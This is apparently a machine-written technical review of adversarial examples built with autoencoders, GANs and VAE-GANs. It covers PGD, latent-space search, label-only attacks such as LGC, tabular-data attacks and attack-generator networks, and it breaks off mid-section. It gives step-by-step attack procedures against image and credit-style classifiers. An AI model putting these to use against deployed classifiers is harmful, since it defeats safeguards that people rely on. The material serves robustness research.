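# Adversarial Examples Made by Autoencoders and Other Generative Models: How They Are Produced, Whether They Transfer, and Whether Classifiers Have Been Trained Against Them

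## Adversarial examples, autoencoders and the data manifold

An adversarial example is an input made so that a classifier mislabels it, although its true label is clear to a person. The classifier is usually a neural network that sorts images into classes, and the textbook adversarial example is a photograph with a faint pattern added to its pixels. An attacker can also make one with a generative model, which is a network trained to produce new data that resemble real data, such as handwritten digits or faces. The attacker can search the model's outputs for an image that the classifier mislabels, or retrain the model to produce such images on its own. When the attack succeeds, the result looks like ordinary data, with no added noise. Researchers want to know how often it succeeds, whether the images also fool classifiers that the attacker had no access to, and whether training a classifier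 on them makes it harder to fool.

Attacks on classifiers are older than deep learning. *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2020) traces them to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, and after them Lowd and Meek, got spam past linear filters by editing the emails. Szegedy and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial example" around 2014 in their work on deep networks. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) lists the findings of that work. On some datasets, including the photo collection ImageNet, people could not tell the altered images from the originals by eye. The same altered image also often fooled classifiers that had a different architecture or were trained on a different part of the data. This is called transfer, and it means an attacker may not need to see the model under attack.

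### The distance limit and PGD

"Clear to a person" is hard to compute, so most papers use a distance limit instead. Given an original input $x$ with label $y$, the attacker may add any change $\delta$ whose size stays below a limit $\varepsilon$, which produces the attacked input $x+\delta$. Papers usually measure size with one of three norms. $L_0$ counts the changed pixels, $L_2$ is the Euclidean distance, and $L_\infty$ is the largest change to any single pixel. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025) shows how small the limit can be. A standard image classifier labelled a photograph "robin" with 98.23% confidence, but a change of at most 4/255 of the brightness range per pixel made it choose a wrong class.

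The standard way to find such a change is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the reference attack of their study:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)\right)$$

Here $\theta$ is the classifier's weights and $L$ is its loss, which grows as the prediction moves away from the true label. The gradient shows which direction to change each pixel to raise the loss. The attacker moves each pixel by a small step $\alpha$ in that direction, and the projection $\Pi$ then brings the image back into the allowed set $\mathcal{S}$ around $x$. If the classifier has no defence, its predicted label has usually changed after a few tens of rounds. The fast gradient sign method, which is older and weaker, takes a single large step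 of size $\varepsilon$.

PGD might miss the worst input. To check, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers, so they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. The conjecture is based on two datasets of small images, and they acknowledge that isolated worse points may exist.

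For generative attacks, $\mathcal{S}$ itself is the more important restriction. A slightly different handwritten 5 may differ from the original in many pixels, and by far more than any usual $\varepsilon$ allows, but it is still a 5. Adversarial examples that need not be small changes to an existing input are called unrestricted, and distance limits do not apply to them.

### What the attacker can see

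A white-box attacker has the architecture and weights of the target classifier (the model the attack is meant to fool) and can run PGD on it directly.

An attacker with query access sends inputs to the system and reads its outputs, then either estimates a gradient from how the outputs change or searches by trial and error. Serban and colleagues point out that the system may return a probability for every class or only the predicted label, and that it may answer any number of queries or only a few.

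An attacker with no access to the target classifier can only attack a surrogate, a classifier that the attacker can inspect, and hope that the attack transfers. In what Guo and colleagues call the grey-box case, the attacker knows the target's architecture but not its weights, and can use that knowledge to build a closer surrogate.

Many papers use "black-box" both for attacks that can query the target model and for attacks that have no access to it, which makes their results hard to compare. In *Adversarial Transformation Networks*, Baluja and Fischer (2017) distinguish the two cases. They consider transferring an attack from one model to another easier than working only from the target's outputs with no relevant model to inspect.

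Attack success rates also need careful reading because papers calculate them differently. Guo and colleagues divide the number of successful adversarial examples by the total number of adversarial examples, while Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, count only test images that the classifier got right before the attack. If a classifier errs on 5% of clean images, a rate calculated over all images can count those errors as successful attacks, even though they occur without an attack. Targeted attacks are also harder than untargeted ones because they need one particular wrong label rather than any wrong label.

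### Adversarial training

Adversarial training means training the classifier on attacks made against it while it learns. Mądry and colleagues state it as a minimisation over the weights of the worst-case loss:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\Big[\,\max_{x'\in x+\mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x', y)\Big]$$

Here $x'$ is any allowed version of $x$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over labelled inputs. The inner maximum is the attack, which finds the allowed change to each training input that increases the loss most. The outer minimum is ordinary training on the attacked inputs with their original labels. In practice, the trainer runs PGD against the current weights on a batch of images, then updates the weights. The attack must be rerun for each batch because the classifier keeps changing. Szegedy and colleagues had already seen that adversarial examples in the training set could help, but their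 method of finding them was too slow to repeat during training. Recipes vary; Stutz and colleagues, for instance, train on half clean and half attacked images.

If the worst-case loss over the set of allowed changes $\mathcal{S}$ is small, no attack within $\mathcal{S}$ works. PGD only approximates this worst case, so the guarantee depends on how well it searches, and it does not cover changes outside $\mathcal{S}$. However, the formula does not require $\mathcal{S}$ to be a small ball of pixel changes. If $\mathcal{S}$ is replaced with the set of images that a generative model can produce around $x$, the same expression describes training against generated examples.

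Such a classifier withstands attacks better when the attacker has less access to it. On CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the 2017 network of Mądry and colleagues kept 46% accuracy against their strongest full-access attack and more than 64% against the weaker black-box and transfer attacks. These figures are out of date as a measure of robustness, but they show why a defence tested only on transferred examples may look stronger than it is.

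### Autoencoders and their relatives

An autoencoder consists of two networks trained together. The encoder turns an input into a short vector, the latent code, and the decoder reconstructs the input from that code. Training reduces the difference between the input and its reconstruction. Because the code is much shorter than the input, it can hold only the main ways in which the data vary. A plain autoencoder is poor at generating new images because its training does not control what the decoder produces from codes that no real image produced.

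The variational autoencoder (VAE) of Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, addresses this by controlling where the codes lie. Its encoder gives a distribution $q(z|x)$ over codes, normally a Gaussian with a mean $\mu$ and a spread $\sigma$ for each coordinate. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{VAE}} = -\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}\left[\log p(x|z)\right] + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\right)$$

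The first term, the reconstruction error, measures how improbable the original $x$ is under the result of drawing a code for $x$ and decoding it. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the distribution of codes for $x$ is from a fixed prior $p(z)$, usually a standard Gaussian. In the Gaussian case it equals $\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_j(\mu_j^2+\sigma_j^2-1-\log\sigma_j^2)$, which is zero only when every mean $\mu_j$ is 0 and every standard deviation $\sigma_j$ is 1. The two terms conflict, since perfect reconstruction would favour codes that lie far apart. Kingma and Welling write the same quantity with the opposite sign, as a lower bound on the log-probability of the data, and maximise it. After training, the decoder can turn a code drawn from the prior into a new image.

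A generative adversarial network (GAN) has no encoder. In the version of Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, a generator $G$ turns random codes into images, and a discriminator $D$ estimates the probability that an image is real:

$$\min_G \max_D\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{data}}}\left[\log D(x)\right] + \mathbb{E}_{z\sim p_z}\left[\log(1-D(G(z)))\right]$$

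Goodfellow and colleagues compare the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to police. With enough capacity and ideal training, the generator reproduces the data distribution and the discriminator outputs ½ everywhere. Real training can go wrong, for example when the generator maps too many codes to the same image. "Adversarial" here refers to the game between the two networks, not to adversarial examples.

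Larsen, Sønderby and colleagues (2015), in *Autoencoding beyond pixels using a learned similarity metric*, combined the VAE and the GAN into the VAE-GAN. They objected that the VAE's pixel-by-pixel error is large when an image shifts slightly, although a person would barely notice the shift. In a VAE-GAN, one network serves as both decoder and generator, and the reconstruction error compares the original and reconstructed images by their features inside the discriminator. The loss combines the VAE's divergence term, this reconstruction error and the GAN loss. The discriminator does not train on the reconstruction error, because it could reduce that error to zero by making all features alike. On 64-by-64 face images, the plain VAE produced a sharp middle of the face and blurred the rest, while the VAE-GAN produced sharper images with more natural textures. The VAE-GAN also keeps an encoder,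 which an attacker needs to start from a given real image.

The adversarial autoencoder applies a discriminator to the codes rather than the images. Makhzani, Goodfellow and colleagues (2015), in *Adversarial Autoencoders*, alternate between reducing the reconstruction error and training the encoder so that a discriminator cannot tell its codes from samples of a chosen distribution. The second step replaces the divergence term in the VAE. They compared the two models on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with two-dimensional codes and a Gaussian prior. The VAE mapped no test images to several local regions of the code space, while the adversarial autoencoder filled the space. Such gaps could matter for an attack, since a search through the codes may enter a region where the training data had little influence on the decoder's output.

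### On the manifold, according to a model

Setting the 784 pixels of a small greyscale image at random almost always produces static. Images of handwritten digits vary in far fewer ways, such as slant, stroke width and shape. The data manifold is the lower-dimensional part of input space where real data lie, and an on-manifold adversarial example is a misclassified input on this manifold.

Stutz and colleagues add a second condition to the definition of an adversarial example. For an input with true label $y$ and a classifier $f$, the altered version $\tilde{x}$ must satisfy $f(\tilde{x}) \neq y$, and $y$ must still be the most probable label of $\tilde{x}$ under the true data distribution. Without the second condition, changing an image of a 5 into an image of a 6 could count as a successful attack.

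Researchers cannot check exactly, on real data, whether an adversarial example lies on the data manifold or keeps its original label. Stutz and colleagues built one synthetic dataset whose manifold is known. It contains the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts, randomly shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated by a program. No such program exists for handwritten characters, clothing or faces, so they trained a separate VAE-GAN for each class and used its outputs to approximate the manifold. They concede that the resulting examples are "strictly speaking not always part of the true manifold", and point to an irregular "A". The labels depend on the same approximation, so an image from the decoder trained on fives counts as a five, although a person might disagree.

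An on-manifold example reported in a paper is normally an image produced by a generative model. How well the model's outputs approximate the real data manifold depends on the model. If a VAE produces blurred faces, its "manifold" consists of blurred faces. A single paper can also use more than one approximation. Stutz and colleagues produced their handwritten-character attacks with VAE-GANs but measured distance from the manifold using the 50 nearest training images.

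### Attacks on generative models and attacks made with them

Much of this vocabulary is also used in a different subject, where the generative model is the target of the attack. Kos, Fischer and Song (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Generative Models*, imagine a sender and a receiver who share a VAE to save bandwidth. The sender encodes a picture and sends only the code, which the receiver decodes. An attacker who also has a copy of the VAE gives the sender a picture of a kitten, altered so slightly that it still looks like a kitten, and the receiver's decoder turns the code into a different image that the attacker chose.

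Kos and colleagues tried three ways of altering the pixels. The classifier-based attack attaches a classifier to the codes and changes the image until that classifier outputs the target class. The reconstruction-based attack changes the image until its reconstruction matches that of a target image, and the code-based attack changes it until its code is close to a target code. On MNIST, the classifier-based attack reduced the attached classifier's accuracy to 0%, and every wrong prediction matched the target. Many reconstructions still did not look like the target digit, so the classifier was easier to fool than the decoder. On SVHN, a set of cropped house numbers, the code-based attack produced about 85 convincing zeros in 100 reconstructions, compared with about 5 for the reconstruction-based attack. Kos and colleagues call the code-based attack consistently the best, but they report even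 better results from the reconstruction-based attack on faces, so the ranking seems to depend on the data. They also mention that 2 of 12 altered house numbers already looked like zeros, so those two hardly count as deceptions.

In all of these attacks, the attacker changes pixels to make the VAE-GAN fail. Attacks made with generative models instead use the VAE-GAN or a related model to fool a separate classifier. The term "latent attack" appears in both literatures, so it helps to check which network is the target.

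The abbreviation AAE is also confusing because it has two meanings. It stands for the adversarial autoencoder of Makhzani and colleagues, which is not an attack method. Baluja and Fischer use it for "adversarial autoencoding", in which a network learns to reproduce its input with changes that make a fixed classifier mislabel the result.

Attackers use generative models in two main ways. In latent search, the attacker leaves the trained model unchanged and searches for a latent code whose decoded image the target classifier misclassifies, repeating the search for each new image. An attack generator is a network that the attacker trains until its outputs fool the classifier. The trained network then produces each new adversarial example in a single pass. Guo and colleagues sort attacks into those that optimise a single image and those that train a network to produce a distribution of deceptive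 images. Attack generators fit the second category. Latent search fits neither very well, because it optimises one image at a time but can reach only images that the generative model can produce.

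## Searching an autoencoder's latent space for a misclassified input

Latent search is simplest when the attacker can compute gradients through the target classifier. For one input, it goes like this:

1. Encode the input $x$ to get its latent code $z$.
2. Add a change $\zeta$ to the code, starting from zero or from a small random value.
3. Decode $z+\zeta$ and give the result to the classifier.
4. Compute the classifier's loss for the true label $y$. Send the gradient back through the classifier and then through the decoder, which shows how each coordinate of $\zeta$ affects the loss.
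5. Move $\zeta$ a small step in the direction that raises the loss. If it now exceeds the latent limit, the largest change to the code that the attacker allows, bring it back to the limit.
6. Return to step 3 until the label changes or the steps run out.

This is PGD with the code in place of the pixels. Stutz and colleagues write the objective as

$$\max_{\zeta}\; L\big(f(\mathrm{dec}(z+\zeta)),\,y\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\zeta\|_\infty\le\eta$$

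where $f$ is the classifier, $\mathrm{dec}$ is the decoder and $\eta$ is the latent limit. They set $\eta$ to 0.3, for codes of ten numbers. The prior is a standard Gaussian, so the attack can shift each number by up to 0.3 standard deviations. They also keep every number in the changed code between −2 and 2. Under the prior, any single number falls in that range about 95% of the time, so more extreme values were rare in the decoder's training.

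Step 4 is where latent search and a pixel attack part ways. By the chain rule, the gradient for the code is

$$\nabla_{\zeta} L = J^{\top}\,\nabla_{x} L$$

where $J$ is the decoder's Jacobian, a table of how much each pixel changes when each coordinate of the code changes. If the classifier is very sensitive to some pixel pattern that the decoder cannot draw, the multiplication by $J^\top$ removes that pattern from the gradient.

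### A two-dimensional example

Suppose all real data lie on the horizontal axis of a plane, so that the decoder is $\mathrm{dec}(z)=(z,0)$. A classifier labels a point positive when its score, $x_1+5x_2-0.5$, is above 0. The attack starts at $z=1$, which decodes to the point $(1,0)$ and has a score of 0.5.

An attacker who can move in any direction moves directly against the gradient $(1,5)$. The smallest change that brings the score to zero has length $0.5/\sqrt{26}$, about 0.098, and ends near $(0.981,\,-0.096)$. Nearly all of that movement is vertical, away from the line where the data lie.

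The latent attacker can change only $z$. The Jacobian is $(1,0)^\top$, so the gradient with respect to the code is 1, and the classifier's large sensitivity to $x_2$ has no effect on it. The search has to reach $z=0.5$, a distance of 0.5, which is about five times as far as an attack in the full plane has to move. With a latent limit of 0.3, the search would stop at $z=0.7$ with a score of 0.2 and fail, although the full-plane attack succeeds with a third of that distance.

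Whether the point at $z=0.5$ is an adversarial example depends on the true labels. If the true boundary is at $z=0$, the classifier mislabels all real data between 0 and 0.5, and the latent search has found one of these ordinary errors. If the true boundary is at $z=0.5$, the classifier makes no errors on the line, so latent search has nothing to find. The short step off the line still changes the classifier's label, even though the point has hardly moved.

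Stutz and colleagues argue that real classifiers should behave like this one. A well-trained classifier has a loss near zero on the data manifold, so the loss barely varies along the manifold around a given image. A function that is constant along a surface has a gradient at right angles to it, so gradient attacks on pixels leave the manifold. The same argument implies that the gradient in step 4 should be close to zero, because the decoder can only move the image along the manifold. Latent search therefore works only to the extent that the loss does vary along the manifold. In their experiments, on-manifold examples were "significantly harder to obtain" than ordinary ones.

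### One VAE-GAN for each class

To keep the true label fixed, Stutz and colleagues attack each image through the VAE-GAN that they trained on its class. Their VAE-GAN differs from the original one of Larsen and colleagues in that it compares reconstructions pixel by pixel and ignores the discriminator's features. The encoder and decoder minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{enc}}=\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}\big[\lambda\|x-\mathrm{dec}(z)\|_1\big]+D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

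$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{dec}}=\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}\big[\lambda\|x-\mathrm{dec}(z)\|_1-\log \mathrm{dis}(\mathrm{dec}(z))\big]$$

where $\mathrm{dis}$ is the discriminator's estimate that an image is real. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much faithful reconstruction counts against the other terms. It needed tuning by dataset and sometimes by class. On the handwritten-character set EMNIST, most classes worked with 2.5, but the digit 1 needed 5.6.

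The resulting attacks change features a person can name. One removed the tail of a handwritten 8, and another removed the collar from a pullover. On the synthetic letters, where the program that made the data serves as an exact decoder, the attacks move, rotate or slant the letter. The results on faces were poor because the VAE-GANs were poor.

The attacker makes five runs from random starting points, each with at most 40 steps of the Adam optimiser, so each image takes at most 200 passes through the decoder and classifier. The restarts probably matter because a single run cannot cross the allowed range of −0.3 to 0.3. Adam moves each coordinate by roughly the learning rate, here 0.005, at every step, so 40 steps move it about 0.2.

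The attacker needs the classifier's weights, the true label of each input, and an encoder and decoder for every class. That is manageable for clothing in ten categories. Training a separate VAE-GAN for each of ImageNet's thousand classes would be a lot of work, and some classes may have too few photographs to train one.

*Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (Song, Shu and colleagues, 2018) avoids this problem by searching a conditional GAN, whose generator takes a class as well as a code. The attacker sets the class to 5, for example, and looks for a code whose image the classifier classifies as another digit. A GAN has no encoder, so the search can start from a random code without a real image. The image's true label is 5 only if the generator draws a 5, which it can fail to do for unusual codes.

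Some earlier attacks changed the pixels first and then projected the altered image onto the manifold. Stutz and colleagues instead change the latent code directly, so every candidate image given to the classifier is already a decoder output.

### Tables with numbers and categories

Latent search is also used on data where pixel-style changes make little sense. A row in a bank's records might hold an age, an income and a job category. Programs usually store a category as a list of zeros with a single one. Any two different jobs, such as $[0,1,0]$ and $[1,0,0]$, are an $L_2$ distance of $\sqrt{2}$ apart, while the age can change by any small amount. A single distance limit over the whole row therefore either rules out changes of category or allows very large changes to the numbers.

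He, Stevens and colleagues (2025), in *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data*, train a VAE that puts both kinds of column into one continuous code of 8 or 16 numbers. The encoder first turns each category into a short vector and then mixes it with the numerical columns. The decoder returns a value for each numerical column and a probability for each category. Training minimises

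$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}\Big[\|x^{\text{num}}-\tilde{x}^{\text{num}}\|^2+L_{\text{cat}}(x^{\text{cat}},\tilde{x}^{\text{cat}})\Big]+\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big)+\alpha\,L_{\text{cls}}(h(z),y)$$

The first two terms are the reconstruction errors for numerical and categorical columns. The last term comes from a small classifier $h$ that predicts the label from the latent code, and it pushes the classes apart in latent space. With this term, the autoencoder reconstructed numerical columns more accurately on all six datasets.

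The attack then minimises a margin loss plus a penalty on the size of the change, here called $\delta$:

$$\lambda\cdot\max\Big(f(\tilde{x})_y-\max_{i\neq y}f(\tilde{x})_i+\kappa,\;0\Big)+\|\delta\|_2^2,\qquad \tilde{x}=\mathrm{dec}(z+\delta)$$

Here $f(\tilde{x})_i$ is the classifier's raw score for class $i$. The first part is the true class's lead over the highest-scoring other class, and it drops to zero once their scores are equal. A positive $\kappa$ would require the other class to lead by a margin, but He and colleagues set it to 0. The algorithm encodes the row to the mean of its code distribution and starts from $\delta=0$. It then decodes, scores the result and takes a gradient step of size 0.1, repeating this for up to 300 steps or until $\delta$ stops changing. At the end, each category column takes its most probable value. Choosing that value has no useful gradient, and the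 published pseudocode doesn't specify how the search handles this.

This search has no fixed limit on how far it can move in latent space, but the penalty acts like one, as the two-dimensional example shows. Suppose the positive class has the score $x_1+5x_2-0.5$ and the negative class has a score of 0. Starting from $z=1$, the attacker minimises $\lambda\max(0.5+\delta,0)+\delta^2$, where $\delta$ is the change in $z$. With $\lambda=1$, the minimum is at $\delta=-0.5$, exactly on the boundary. With $\lambda=0.5$, it is at $\delta=-0.25$, and the label does not change. Starting from $z=2$ with $\lambda=1$, the search again moves by 0.5 and stops far from the boundary, and more steps would not help. He and colleagues used $\lambda=1$, the top of the range they tested, for all their datasets.

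They compared this attack with ordinary PGD on the columns and with a version of the hard-limit search of Stutz and colleagues, which they ran in the same VAE. The success rates against a standard neural network, in percent, were:

| Dataset | PGD on the columns | Latent search with a hard limit | Latent search with the margin loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 95.8 | 59.2 | 51.0 |
| Phishing (websites) | 96.8 | 93.0 | 98.0 |
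| German (credit) | 89.5 | 18.1 | 9.4 |
| Electricity (price changes) | 62.6 | 73.2 | 80.2 |
| Pendigits (pen strokes) | 85.4 | 66.0 | 90.8 |
| Covertype (forests) | 95.0 | 85.1 | 88.7 |

The method works poorly on the German credit data, which have only 1,000 rows, too few to train the VAE properly. The decoder restored just 74% of the category values, and none of the latent attacks that He and colleagues tried had a success rate above 18.1% against any of three classifiers. On the Adult dataset, the latent attacks still did much worse than PGD, even though the reconstruction was good. The latent attacks succeeded less often, but fewer of the rows they altered counted as statistical outliers on four of the six datasets.

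Across all three classifiers, the latent attack with the margin loss had a higher success rate than the hard-limit version in 10 of 18 cases. Some of the difference may come from the number of steps, because the margin-loss attack could take up to 300, while the hard-limit version kept the settings of ordinary PGD and took 10.

As with most gradient attacks, the attacker needs the classifier's weights. Because one VAE covers all classes, nothing in the objective prevents the search from changing the input's true label. A person can check for this in a picture of a pullover, but not in a loan application, because nobody can tell by looking whether the altered applicant would have repaid.

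### Searching without gradients

The attacker has the decoder but often can only send inputs to the classifier and read its outputs. Step 4 then fails because the attacker cannot compute the classifier's gradient. The attacker can instead search by trial and error, which is far more practical over the ten or a hundred numbers in the code than over thousands of pixels.

Zhao, Dua and Singh (2018), in *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*, use a GAN for images. Because a GAN has no encoder, they train an inverter, an extra network that finds a code for a given image. Stutz and colleagues, who use gradients in their own search, describe this one as random sampling of the latent space. Each sample requires one query to the classifier, and without gradients to guide the search, most samples fail to produce a misclassified input. For text, Zhao, Dua and Singh replace the GAN with an adversarially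 regularised autoencoder, which uses a discriminator to shape the codes of sentences and is closely related to the adversarial autoencoder of Makhzani and colleagues. It gives the attacker a continuous space to search, although words themselves cannot change by small amounts. The image attacks instead use VAE-GANs, GANs and plain autoencoders.

A genetic algorithm makes the trial and error less blind. Wang, Enoch and Kim (2022), in *Semantic Preserving Adversarial Attack Generation with Autoencoder and Genetic Algorithm*, start with 50 random changes to the code of one image. They score each change, keep the best five, and create the rest of the next generation by recombining and slightly mutating good ones. The score is

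$$\text{fitness}=\begin{cases}A-\alpha P-\beta S & \text{if the classifier is wrong}\\ A & \text{if it is still right}\end{cases}$$

$A$ is the gap between the classifier's two highest class probabilities, positive if the classifier is wrong and negative if it is right. $P$ is the size of the change in pixels, and $S$ is its size in the latent code. While the classifier is right, only its confidence affects the search, so the search moves toward the nearest error. Once the classifier is wrong, the search moves toward smaller changes and more confident errors. $P$ is measured from the reconstructed image, so it excludes the error the autoencoder introduced in reconstruction.

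The attack needs class probabilities, which many systems don't provide. With 50 candidates and 150 generations, it also has to run the classifier about 7,500 times per image. Wang and colleagues report 100% success on the first 100 training images of both MNIST and CIFAR10. In the same experiments, the boundary attack, which changes pixels and uses only predicted labels, also reached 100% on MNIST, with changes about a third as large. It was more than ten times faster on CIFAR10.

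Targeted attacks on CIFAR10 mostly failed or produced badly distorted images. They worked when the original and target classes were already similar, such as cat and dog or automobile and truck. Wang and colleagues attribute the poor results to the decoder, which only allows changes that follow patterns it has learned. They also count as invalid an attack that removed the upper part of the digit 9 and made it look like a 4.

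### ManiGen

Liu, Khalil and colleagues (2020), in *ManiGen*, ask even less of the classifier. Their attack only needs to know whether each answer is right or wrong. They describe it as a search along the manifold, but it changes pixels and never edits a code. A plain autoencoder, $\mathrm{AE}$, guides the search through this objective:

$$\min_{\delta}\; D(x,\delta)-c\,\big\|\mathrm{AE}(x+\delta)-\mathrm{AE}(x)\big\|_2$$

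Here $D$ is the $L_2$ size of the pixel change and $c$ is a weight. The attack looks for a small change to the image that causes a large change in its reconstruction. Liu and colleagues assume that two images that are close in pixels but far apart for the autoencoder will also be different for the classifier. They considered measuring the autoencoder distance between codes instead of reconstructions, but the attacked images looked more like the originals when they used reconstructions.

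The objective does not include the classifier. In the two-dimensional example, a perfect autoencoder would map every point to the nearest point on the line, and the objective would reward movement along the line equally in either direction, including to the right, away from the boundary. Only checking whether the classifier's answers were right or wrong could show that the search had gone the wrong way.

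Kos and colleagues showed that small pixel changes can completely throw off a real autoencoder's reconstruction. ManiGen looks for changes of that kind, so it in effect attacks an autoencoder, and the attacker then tries the results on a classifier. The images fit this reading. Several of the ManiGen digits show stray white and dark pixels, while Stutz and colleagues' attacks remove a tail or a collar.

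It nevertheless worked on undefended classifiers. Liu and colleagues attacked 384 images from each of three datasets. Accuracy fell from 99.7% to 0% on MNIST and from 89.5% to 0% on CIFAR10. On STL10, a set of larger colour photographs, it fell from 87.7% to 1.5%. They don't report the number of queries or the average size of the changes, so the result is hard to judge, since any classifier fails if the change is large enough.

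### Predicted labels only

Since 2020, attacks that see nothing but the predicted label have become much more economical, and Khine, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, bring one of them into latent space. They start from a problem with decoder outputs. A photograph that has passed through an autoencoder loses fine detail, so even with no attack it looks worse than the original. Their attack (LGC) therefore adds only the difference that the change of code makes:

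$$\Phi(z)=x_0+G(z)-G(z_s)$$

Here $x_0$ is the original photograph, $z_s$ is its code and $G$ is the decoder. If the code does not change, the two decoded images cancel and the result is the original photograph. When Khine and colleagues used the decoder output directly, the images were blurred and had inaccurate colours.

The search goes as follows. The attacker moves from $z_s$ in a random direction until the label changes, and then halves the interval repeatedly to find a code $z_b$ on the boundary. Small random changes $u_k$ around $z_b$ show which way the boundary faces:

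$$\hat{n}\approx\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\phi\big(\Phi(z_b+\sigma u_k)\big)\,u_k$$

where $\phi$ is 1 if the classifier is fooled and −1 if it is not. Directions that tend to fool the classifier add up, and the others cancel. The attacker then draws a semicircle with $z_s$ and $z_b$ as its ends, in the plane that contains $\hat{n}$, and looks for the place where the semicircle crosses the boundary. No point on it is farther from $z_s$ than $z_b$ is, so the change to the code can only shrink from one round to the next.

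Estimating $\hat{n}$ takes most of the queries. Round $t$ uses $30\sqrt{t}$ of them for this, so 1,000 queries allow at most 13 rounds and 10,000 allow about 60. The next table gives the average $L_2$ size of the change on 200 ImageNet photographs, or 200 pairs for targeted attacks. HSJA and CGBA are label-only attacks that work on pixels, and LGC takes its semicircular search from CGBA. ResNet-50 is a standard convolutional classifier, and ViT is a standard transformer classifier.

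| Attack | Classifier | Wrong label wanted | 1,000 queries | 2,500 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LGC | ResNet-50 | any | 7.3 | 3.9 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| HSJA | ResNet-50 | any | 29.0 | 15.4 | 8.6 | 4.7 |
| LGC | ViT | any | 11.0 | 5.6 | 3.9 | 3.1 |
| CGBA | ViT | any | 13.2 | 5.5 | 3.0 | 1.7 |
| LGC | ResNet-50 | one in particular | 65.9 | 41.9 | 24.3 | 12.8 |
| HSJA | ResNet-50 | one in particular | 61.9 | 49.6 | 37.0 | 21.6 |

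These photographs have about 150,000 pixel values, so a change of length 2.4 typically alters each value by 1.6 brightness levels out of 255. LGC's advantage is clearest when the attacker has few queries and any wrong label will do. With more queries, attacks on pixels can catch up, and CGBA is ahead on ViT from 2,500 queries onward. Khine and colleagues claim that LGC's targeted attacks on ResNet-50 need changes six times smaller than those of earlier methods. That is true in comparison with CGBA, which hardly progresses on this task, but the factor is 1.7 in comparison with HSJA.

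Khine and colleagues explain the good results partly by geometry. If the code has $k$ numbers, the decoder's outputs form a surface of at most $k$ dimensions. They prove that the set of all differences between two decoder outputs has at most $2k$ dimensions, and conclude that their attack can use up to twice as many dimensions. But that limit is for differences in which both outputs can vary, and in the attack one of them, $G(z_s)$, is fixed for a given photograph. The images the attack can reach are therefore the decoder's surface shifted to pass through $x_0$, and shifting a surface does not add dimensions. The other explanation they give, that the subtraction removes the reconstruction error, is better.

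The shift is a drawback for anyone who wants on-manifold examples, because the decoder could no longer have produced the attacked photograph and so gives no assurance that it is realistic. In the two-dimensional example, a starting point at $(1,\,0.2)$ would reach the classifier's boundary at $(-0.5,\,0.2)$, just as far from the line as it began.

An earlier label-only attack, Latent-HSJA, does use only decoder outputs. It runs HSJA on the codes of StyleGAN2, a GAN that must be trained separately for each kind of image, such as faces. Khine and colleagues say it achieves targeted attacks in under 20,000 queries. They also report that LGC beats it on faces at every number of queries, but their own figures show Latent-HSJA ahead when the task was to fool a gender classifier with 1,000 queries. It scored 0.052 and LGC scored 0.111 on LPIPS, a measure of visible change that compares images by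 the features of a neural network and is lower for more similar images. By 3,000 queries LGC was ahead.

Targeted attacks with LGC may also need more than predicted labels from the target classifier. They need a starting code that the classifier already assigns to the wanted class, which the attacker gets by encoding an image of that class. If the classifier does not assign the decoded image to that class, Khine and colleagues adjust the code for up to 50 gradient steps on a classification loss, but they do not name the classifier used to compute it. If it is the target classifier, the attack has used more than predicted labels, since labels alone do not provide a gradient, and if it is a surrogate, this step depends on transfer.

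## Training an encoder-decoder to produce adversarial examples

Latent search starts from scratch for every image. With an attack generator $G$, most of the work happens in advance, when the attacker trains its weights $\theta$. Baronov, Vorobev and colleagues (2026), in *GENADA*, describe the goal as finding the weights that make the classifier's average loss as large as possible:

$$\max_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\Big[L\big(f(x+G_\theta(x)),\,y\big)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|G_\theta(x)\|\le\varepsilon$$

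The classifier $f$ stays fixed. By the chain rule, each image contributes this gradient to the generator's weights:

$$\left(\frac{\partial G_\theta(x)}{\partial\theta}\right)^{\!\top}\nabla_{x'}L,\qquad x'=x+G_\theta(x)$$

The factor $\nabla_{x'}L$ is the same gradient that PGD computes. PGD uses it to change one image and then discards it, whereas here it updates the weights of $G$, which the attacker will use for every later image. The attacker needs the weights of the classifier, or of a surrogate, to compute this gradient during training, but needs only $G$ afterwards.

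Under the same limit, a perfect search would do at least as well as any generator, because it can pick the best change for each image separately. Real searches sometimes stop at poor solutions, so a generator can do better than they do.

### Adding a change or redrawing the image

The Adversarial Transformation Networks (ATNs) of Baluja and Fischer come in two versions. The perturbation version computes a change, adds it to the image and squeezes the sum into the valid range of pixel values. The autoencoding version redraws the whole image. In both, the attacker trains one network for each target class $t$ by minimising

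$$\sum_{x}\;\beta\,L_2\big(g_\theta(x),\,x\big)+L_2\big(f(g_\theta(x)),\,r(f(x),t)\big)$$

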